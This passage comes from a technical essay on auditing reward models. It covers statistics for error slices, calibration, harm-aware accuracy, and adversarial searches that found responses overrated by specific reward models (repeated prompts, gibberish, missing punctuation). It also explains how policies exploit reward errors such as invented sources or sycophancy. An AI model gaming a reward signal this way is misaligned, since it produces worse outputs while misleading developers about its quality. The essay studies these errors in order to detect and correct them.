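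| Test pairs | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Right choice, wrong reason, RRM-32B | Right choice, wrong reason, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

They then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tasks.

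The last two columns of the table suggest a reason. Gemini-3-Pro compared each judge's explanation with a reference explanation and checked whether it identified the decisive difference between the responses. The table shows the share of each judge's correct choices for which the explanation missed that difference. When a user is upset, for example, a judge might correctly prefer the more sympathetic reply but cite its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

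Lai and colleagues suggest counting a judge's choice as correct only if its explanation is also right. This stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' average results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. However, much of that gap comes from one policy, trained with RRM-32B, that collapsed. For the other six judges, all versions of Qwen3, the published results give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy.

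An explanation may not show what determined a judge's choice, and there can be more than one good reason for the choice in a pair. Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the reference explanations, although for HelpSteer3 it worked from human comments.

The training results are better evidence that a judge's reasons matter. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to make the right choice, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with a wrong reason also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only for right choices with right reasons raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered that share to 29.2%. A policy trained with the first judge averaged 59.4 over eight benchmarks, and one trained with the second averaged 61.7.

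### How a wrong ranking can help

Some mistakes make no difference to training, and a few improve it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* explains why, using the way policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, change probabilities. In the simplest case, each response $y$ has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes the response more likely. Training changes that number at the rate

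$$\pi(y)\,\big(M(y)-\bar M\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $M(y)$ is its learned score, and $\bar M$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Because of the factor $\pi(y)$, a common response with a fairly good score can gain on a rare response with an excellent one.

In one of the paper's examples, a prompt has five possible responses. The table gives the initial rates of change under the reference reward and under a learned reward that wrongly scores the mediocre response as low as the bad ones.

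| Response | Starting probability | Reference reward | Rate, reference reward | Learned reward | Rate, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad ones | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the reference reward, the policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time and then stalls, because its responses vary too little to learn much from. Under the learned reward, only the best response becomes more likely, and the policy moves straight to it. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

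This benefit takes time to appear. At first, training on the learned reward slightly lowers the reference reward, while training on the reference would raise it quickly. Best-of-n selection wouldn't benefit from this mistake, because it would treat the mediocre response as no better than a bad one whenever the best response wasn't among the candidates. The proof also assumes that raising the probability of one response doesn't directly raise that of similar ones, which isn't true of a neural network. If the two responses are similar, learning the mediocre one may not hinder learning the best one.

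The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. If the policy was much more likely to follow the easier instruction at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only that one. Giving a point only for following both could teach it both, but in one such setting the policy learned neither in about half of the runs.

Two kinds of mistake are usually harmless:

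- The reward model scores a response wrongly, but still below the policy's average for that prompt. The response generally doesn't gain probability.
- The policy almost never writes the response. Its wrong score then has little effect for a limited time.

In the second case, the guarantee holds only for a limited training time. The longer training lasts, the rarer the response has to be, with the required probability shrinking exponentially. After enough training, a rare response could therefore still take over, as the nonsense response did in the earlier three-response example.

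### Taking the policy into account

The paper uses the first kind of harmless mistake to define harm-aware accuracy. For a preferred response $y^+$ and rejected responses $y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K$ to the same prompt, the reward model gets credit if

$$\max_k M(y^-_k) < \max\{M(y^+),\,\bar M\}.$$

Ordinary accuracy requires every rejected response to score below the preferred one. Harm-aware accuracy also gives credit if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, which the researchers estimated from ten responses per prompt. For example, if the preferred response scores 2, the only rejected one scores 3 and the policy averages 4, harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the wrong ordering as a mistake.

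They tested this by training four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the reference. These are the approximate rank correlations between each kind of accuracy and the rise in reference reward, calculated from the published results:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.1 | 0.4 |
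| OLMo-2-1B | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harm-aware accuracy did clearly better for the two Llama models and made almost no difference for the other two. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and none of these correlations does. Both kinds of accuracy used prompts from the policy's own training data. When the researchers used RewardBench 2 instead, the correlations were negative.

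*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* suggests two reasons why the correlation is still weak. Rankings contain only coarse information about the reference reward, and test sets often leave out relevant prompts and responses. Harm-aware accuracy also uses the policy's average reward from before training, but that average changes as the policy learns.

These experiments suggest that a benchmark score is a reasonable guide for best-of-n selection, especially if the test prompts resemble those in use. For reinforcement learning, a single score is not enough to choose a reward model, and even a very low score doesn't reliably rule one out. RM-Gemma-2B scored only 30.6 on RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score about 25 on most tasks, and it had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the 13 reward models on the training prompts. Yet it gave the second-largest improvement for two of the four policies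 and the third-largest for another.

The result also depends on which policy the reward model trains. Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward had the sixth highest ordinary accuracy, at 82.8%. It gave OLMo-2-1B the largest improvement of any reward model, but made Llama-3.2-1B so much worse that a GPT model preferred the trained version's response to the original's only 0.9% of the time. No score that ignores the policy could have predicted both results. Harm-aware accuracy didn't predict them either, since it was nearly the same for both policies (85.4% for OLMo and 85.0% for Llama).

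## How should an audit be broken down to find exploitable errors?

An audit can help predict the result of training only if the auditor starts with the policy and how the developer will use the scores. The table lists seven steps based on the earlier results.

| Step | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision that the scores will drive | A figure that compares the wrong things, such as a pooled correlation for best-of-n selection | Any error in the reward model itself | None |
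| 2. Compare near-equal responses from the policy to be trained | Poor ordering that easy pairs hide | Bad responses that the policy doesn't write yet | About 2,000 ratings (500 prompts, four responses each) |
| 3. Test a scorer that sees only the prompt | Agreement that comes from prompt difficulty | Wrong orderings within a prompt | None beyond step 2 |
| 4. Vary the time window | Errors that cancel out over an episode | Situations absent from the recorded episodes | None if the reference gives a reward at every step; otherwise, labels for single steps |
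| 5. Edit one property at a time | Right choices for the wrong reasons | Properties that nobody thought to edit | About 300 judgements per property (100 pairs, three people) |
| 6. Report by slice, including groups of people | Errors concentrated in one kind of response, prompt or person | Slices that nobody defined | About 400 pairs per slice for a margin of 4 points |
| 7. Optimize against the reward model and judge the outputs again | Errors that the policy finds and exploits | Errors that a longer run or another policy would find | New labels for every run |

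For best-of-n selection, Landesberg recommends reporting at least the overall correlation, the within-prompt correlation, recovery and top-1 accuracy. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on recovery should be about 7 points, which is small enough to tell a useful judge from a useless one but not to choose between two similar ones.

Step 2 uses near-equal responses because accuracy depends heavily on the gap in quality between responses. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare pairs it had previously scored equally, GPT-5 was right 66.3% of the time if the reference scores were close and 94.1% of the time if they were far apart. An auditor should therefore report accuracy separately for small and large gaps. People also disagree most about near-equal responses, so these pairs may need several judgements each. To save labels, an auditor could follow the idea behind harm-aware accuracy and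 concentrate on bad responses that score above the policy's average.

Steps 3 and 4 take little work if the data already exist. If a sentinel metric that uses only the prompt matches the reference nearly as well as the reward model does, the pooled figure is little evidence that the reward model can choose between responses. For tasks with many steps, the auditor can compare short and long windows, as in the Atari plots of 25 and 1,000 steps. Comparing advantages as well prevents harmless shaping from counting as an error.

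### Why response properties come first

Suppose a reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 90% but is always wrong on the 2% of pairs in which exactly one response cites an invented source. Its accuracy on the other pairs is 0.90/0.98, or 91.8%. Correcting every error on the invented-source pairs would raise overall accuracy only to 92%, so a developer comparing benchmark scores would hardly notice the problem.

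Optimization would quickly exploit a reward model error that favors invented sources. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses to each prompt cite an invented source, and the reward model always scores these above the others. About 2% of random same-prompt pairs contain exactly one such response, but best-of-n selection keeps one whenever one appears, which happens 15% of the time with 16 draws and 63% of the time with 100. In reinforcement learning, suppose these responses score three points more than the others, which all score the same. Under the idealized formula for a KL penalty, their share rises from 1% to 17% at $\lambda=1$ and to 80% at $\lambda=2$.

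Suppose instead that the reward model is always wrong on 2% of prompts, such as those about inheritance tax. Training may make the policy much worse on those prompts, which matters to the people who write them, but they remain 2% of requests because the policy can't make inheritance tax come up more often to raise its reward. (An agent or a chatbot in a long conversation has more influence over its later inputs, so the distinction is less sharp.) An auditor looking for exploitable errors should therefore divide the data by properties of the response before dividing it by topic.

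Some properties of a response are very easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold passages, and the share of the response's words that also appear in the prompt. *BiasReducer* also covers confidence, hedging and sycophancy, which are harder to count.

These slices overlap. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A slice of short responses may therefore contain a larger share of sycophantic ones, and a high error rate there wouldn't show whether length or sycophancy caused it. Editing one property at a time can help separate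 their effects.

### The worst of forty slices

Suppose an auditor divides 2,000 pairs into 40 slices of 50, and the reward model's true accuracy is 80% in every slice. The standard error for one slice is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{50}} \approx 5.7 \text{ points}.$$

The lowest of 40 such results is usually a little more than two standard errors below the average, so the worst slice will typically have a measured accuracy of about 68% by chance. The probability that at least one slice will have a measured accuracy of 70% or less is 92%.

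A simple correction for testing many slices divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of slices. With 40 slices, the auditor would then flag a slice only if its accuracy was 60% or lower. This prevents most false alarms, but it would miss a slice with a true accuracy of 65% nearly three times out of four.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if several come from the same prompt. Four responses to a prompt form six pairs, and each response appears in three of them, so one badly overrated response can cause three errors. Suppose a slice has 48 pairs from eight prompts, and the correlation between the outcomes of two pairs from the same prompt is 0.3. The variance of the estimate is $1+5\times0.3=2.5$ times as large, so the 48 pairs give about as much information as 19 independent ones. The standard error is 9 points instead of 6.

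Landesberg deals with this by resampling whole prompts, a method called a cluster bootstrap. Each round draws as many prompts as the audit contains, with replacement, keeps all the responses to each one, and recalculates the statistic. Landesberg ran 1,000 rounds to obtain 95% confidence intervals. The method is unreliable with as few as eight prompts, so for a small slice it's usually better to take one pair from each of many prompts.

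Shrinkage gives a more realistic estimate for each slice by moving its result towards the overall accuracy. If $a$ is the overall accuracy and $a_s$ is the accuracy observed in slice $s$, the adjusted estimate is

$$a + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_s^2}\,(a_s-a),$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard error for the slice and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across slices. An auditor can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the variance observed between slices. If $\tau$ is 5 points, a slice of 50 pairs that shows 68% has an adjusted accuracy of about 75%. If the slices vary no more than chance predicts, the estimate moves all the way back to 80%.

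But shrinkage can hide a slice that a policy would exploit. Suppose the reward model gets all five pairs in a very small slice wrong. With the same $\tau$, the adjusted accuracy is 74%, which looks unremarkable. Yet a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% would get all five wrong only about once in 3,000 times. The formula works well when true accuracies vary moderately around an average, but badly when one slice is completely different from the rest. An auditor should therefore keep the raw results and investigate any slice with an extreme one.

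The best way to check whether the problem is real is to collect new data. If 200 new pairs from different prompts also give an accuracy of about 68%, it almost certainly is, because a true accuracy of 80% would produce a result between about 74% and 86% in 95% of cases. The auditor should define the slice before seeing the new labels, since adjusting it afterwards would bring back the original selection problem.

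Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much fresh data can matter in an audit. They looked for error patterns in a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the same statistics apply to a reward model. For each property, they compared error rates between examples with and without it, then shuffled the property's yes/no labels to see how large a difference could arise by chance. Properties that passed this test also had to show a difference of at least 10 percentage points on separate examples.

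In one test on questions about long documents, 20 of 34 properties had differences of at least 10 points in the data used for discovery. Only one passed the shuffling test, and its difference fell from 36 points to 5 on the separate examples. In another test, Repantis and colleagues made some questions harder by requiring three table lookups instead of one. The error rate was 65% on the harder questions and 7.5% on the easier ones, and their procedure confirmed the pattern.

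The procedure had little power to find smaller problems. With 80 examples for discovery and 80 for confirmation, it confirmed a simulated 15-point difference only 9% of the time, and it needed a difference of about 36 points to succeed 80% of the time. A clean result from an audit of that size is therefore weak evidence that no problems exist. In simulations with no real patterns, the shuffling procedure also gave more false alarms than the Benjamini-Hochberg method, a standard correction for multiple tests, so most auditors may as well use the standard method.

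### Slices that nobody listed

All of this assumes that somebody has thought of the right slices. Slice discovery methods search for them automatically. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formally defines the problem as finding a subset whose error exceeds the overall error by some threshold and whose members are as coherent as possible. Without the coherence condition the task would be trivial, because the set of all mistakes has an error rate of 100%.

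Many methods represent each example as a list of numbers taken from a neural network, then look for clusters of similar examples with many errors. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), researchers have applied these methods mostly to image classification and a few narrow language tasks. Someone still has to work out what the examples in a cluster have in common and confirm the pattern on new data.

An auditor who suspects a pattern also needs labels showing which examples belong to it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested algorithms that choose which examples to show an annotator. On several known slices of a dataset for detecting toxic comments, asking about the examples with the most uncertain membership gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the membership labels. Slices of reward-model errors may be harder to recognize than slices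 of toxic comments, so the reduction in labels could be smaller.

*UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched the response pairs in RewardBench 2 for surface features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. Apologetic refusals did so with perfect precision in the safety questions. Markdown headers were a clue in the factual questions, and length and formatting were clues in the questions about staying on topic. A reward model could use these features as shortcuts to score well, but the search didn't involve a reward model, so it doesn't show that any model does use them. An auditor can run such a search before collecting any labels and rebalance the test pairs.

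*RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for how the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored 50 pairs of responses. It tested the explanations with edited responses and grouped those that passed into six mechanisms, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed as a number. Training on data that targeted these mechanisms improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general accuracy. This is reasonable evidence that the mechanisms were real, but a search through 50 pairs will probably miss a feature that appears in 1% of responses.

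### Calibration on many groups at once

A reward model can order most pairs in a slice correctly and still be far too confident about them. If it is calibrated, people choose the higher-scoring response in 80% of the pairs where the Bradley-Terry formula gives that response an 80% chance of being chosen.

Calibration over the whole dataset can hide opposite errors. Suppose a reward model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 80% of the time, but they choose it 65% of the time when it is the longer of the two and 95% of the time when it is the shorter. If the two cases are equally common, the average matches the prediction, even though the model gives too much credit for length.

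Multicalibration requires the predictions to be calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. For a group $g$, predicted probability $f$ and outcome $Y$ (1 if people choose the higher-scoring response and 0 if not), the error is

$$\sum_v P(f=v\mid g)\,\big(v-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f=v,\,g]\big)^2.$$

An auditor calculates the calibration error for long responses, flattering responses, medical questions and so on, and looks for the largest errors. Correcting each group separately doesn't work, because a correction for long responses can make the predictions for flattering ones less well calibrated. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes an algorithm that finds the combination of group and predicted value with the largest error, adjusts the predictions there and repeats until all the errors are small. The algorithm is a variant of one published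 by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018.

Listing the groups is often the hard part. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *MCGrad* that companies have made little use of multicalibration partly for this reason, and partly because earlier methods don't scale well and can make predictions worse by other measures. Their method, developed at Meta, doesn't need a list of groups.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models that estimate whether an answer is right, with groups defined by properties of the prompt and response. It also notes that multicalibration isn't the same as accuracy. If 70% of a policy's answers to medical questions are right, a predictor that gives each one a 70% probability is perfectly calibrated on medical questions but can't help choose between two answers to the same question. Groups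 based on response properties reduce this problem because they can separate answers to the same prompt. Even then, the calibration holds only for responses like those in the audit.

### Searching for bad responses that score well

An auditor can search for responses that the reward model overrates instead of waiting for errors to turn up in a sample. A complete search is possible for very short responses, but not for paragraph-length ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scores every token in a model's vocabulary as a one-token response to a prompt, then examines those with the highest and lowest scores. This method requires no human labels. It revealed systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, which persisted when the researchers trained reward models from both base models on the same data.

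Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced a method called Adv-RM that trains a policy to do the searching. The policy earns a high reward for responses that the target reward model scores well and another reward model scores badly. With $M_1$ for the target's score, $M_2$ for the other model's score and a weight $\kappa$ of 8 to 12, it maximizes

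$$M_1(x,y)-\kappa M_2(x,y),$$

as long as $M_1$ stays above the average score of the starting policy's responses to that prompt. The second reward model acts as a cheap stand-in for a human judge during the search.

Four annotators then compared the resulting responses with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored a response higher but the judge considered it worse. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on the target reward alone for three times the best number of updates.

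| Target reward model | Success, Adv-RM (human judges) | Success, ordinary over-training (human judges) | Success, Adv-RM (Llama 405B as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 82% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B Nemotron model to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a list of exploits from auditing one model won't help much in auditing another.

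The middle row also shows the danger of using a language model to judge the outputs again in step 7. Llama 405B accepted most of the responses that people recognized as worse, so an auditor who relied on it would have concluded that the 70B Nemotron model was fairly robust.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the flaws matter, even though an ordinary policy might never write such strange responses. Adding about 1,000 of the responses to the reward model's training data as rejected examples let ordinary reinforcement learning keep improving a policy for two to three times as many updates. The reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. After two rounds of this training, the search no longer found successful attacks.

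Some errors may still have remained. Adv-RM depends on the two reward models disagreeing, so it can miss any mistake they share, which is a serious limitation if they were trained on similar data. It also roughly triples the compute needed for training, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours in these experiments.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) looks for variants of known good and bad responses that receive the wrong scores, without needing a list of properties to vary. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one network to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The detector flags a response if it outscores the human-preferred one and its activations differ from the preferred response's in an unusual direction. A new and better kind of answer might also be flagged,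 so people still need to check the flagged responses.

### Training a new policy from scratch

A policy can do well when trained together with a reward model that would be useless for training a new policy, as Ibarz and colleagues found with frozen rewards in Atari games. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a policy and a reward model together, using comparisons labelled by a program with access to the true reward. They then froze the reward model, trained a fresh policy on it and measured both policies' true returns.

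In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. McKinney and colleagues varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, kept the number of comparisons fixed, and ran 50 retraining tests for each training length. With more training, the original policy earned a higher true return, but new policies trained on its reward model earned a lower one.

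Their likely explanation is that a policy that improves quickly produces mostly good behaviour for comparison. The reward model then learns to distinguish good running from excellent running but sees few examples of the transition from bad to good. A new policy starts out behaving badly, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. In their small grid worlds, however, training the original policy for longer didn't noticeably increase these failures.

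In one of those grid worlds, the policy earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave a state there a very high score. Some new policies did better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five separately trained reward networks removed these failures and hardly changed the original policies' performance. An auditor who watched only the original policies would have seen no reason to prefer the average to a single network.

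The test requires another full training run and judgements of the new policy's behaviour, but no extra labels for training. It matters less to a developer who plans to keep the original policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that the cause of failure may differ in larger ones.

Training a language model from random weights would be impractical, and the reward model will never be used that way. A closer equivalent is to restart from the model the developer intends to train, and preferably also from a second model of a different origin, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend for testing corrections.

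For step 7, it makes sense to save checkpoints of the policy during training and have people compare each one's responses with those of the starting policy, without knowing which is which. Judging 100 prompts at each of five checkpoints takes 500 comparisons and gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at each one. Several rough measurements are more useful than one precise one because reference reward can rise before it falls.

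### What fixed data cannot show

Audit data alone can't determine whether a correction to a reward model will help, but Lamparth and colleagues also proved that comparing trained policies can. The auditor trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then measures the reference reward and each unwanted feature in both policies' responses. The averages are enough to show whether the correction helped and whether it increased another of those features. This test covers only the features on the auditor's list, and because it compares averages, it could miss a change that makes some responses much longer and others much shorter.

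Testing a correction in use can also change how effective it appears. The length correction by Huang and colleagues nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length, but it had mixed effects when Lamparth and colleagues used it for best-of-n selection. On general requests, the length-adjusted win rate fell for two of the five reward models and rose for two others. For one reward model, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

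Enlarging a fixed dataset helps only to a limited extent. If an auditor checks $n$ independent responses and finds no nonsense, the 95% upper limit on the true share of nonsense is about $3/n$. In the earlier example with three possible responses, nonsense made up 0.1% of the starting policy's output and 84% after optimization at $\lambda=2$. The auditor would need to check about 3,000 responses from the starting policy to rule out a 0.1% share.

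Even if nonsense were 100 times rarer, its share would still reach 76% at $\lambda=3$. Ruling it out would take about 300,000 ratings of the starting policy's responses, but rating responses from the policy at $\lambda=3$ would reveal it almost immediately.
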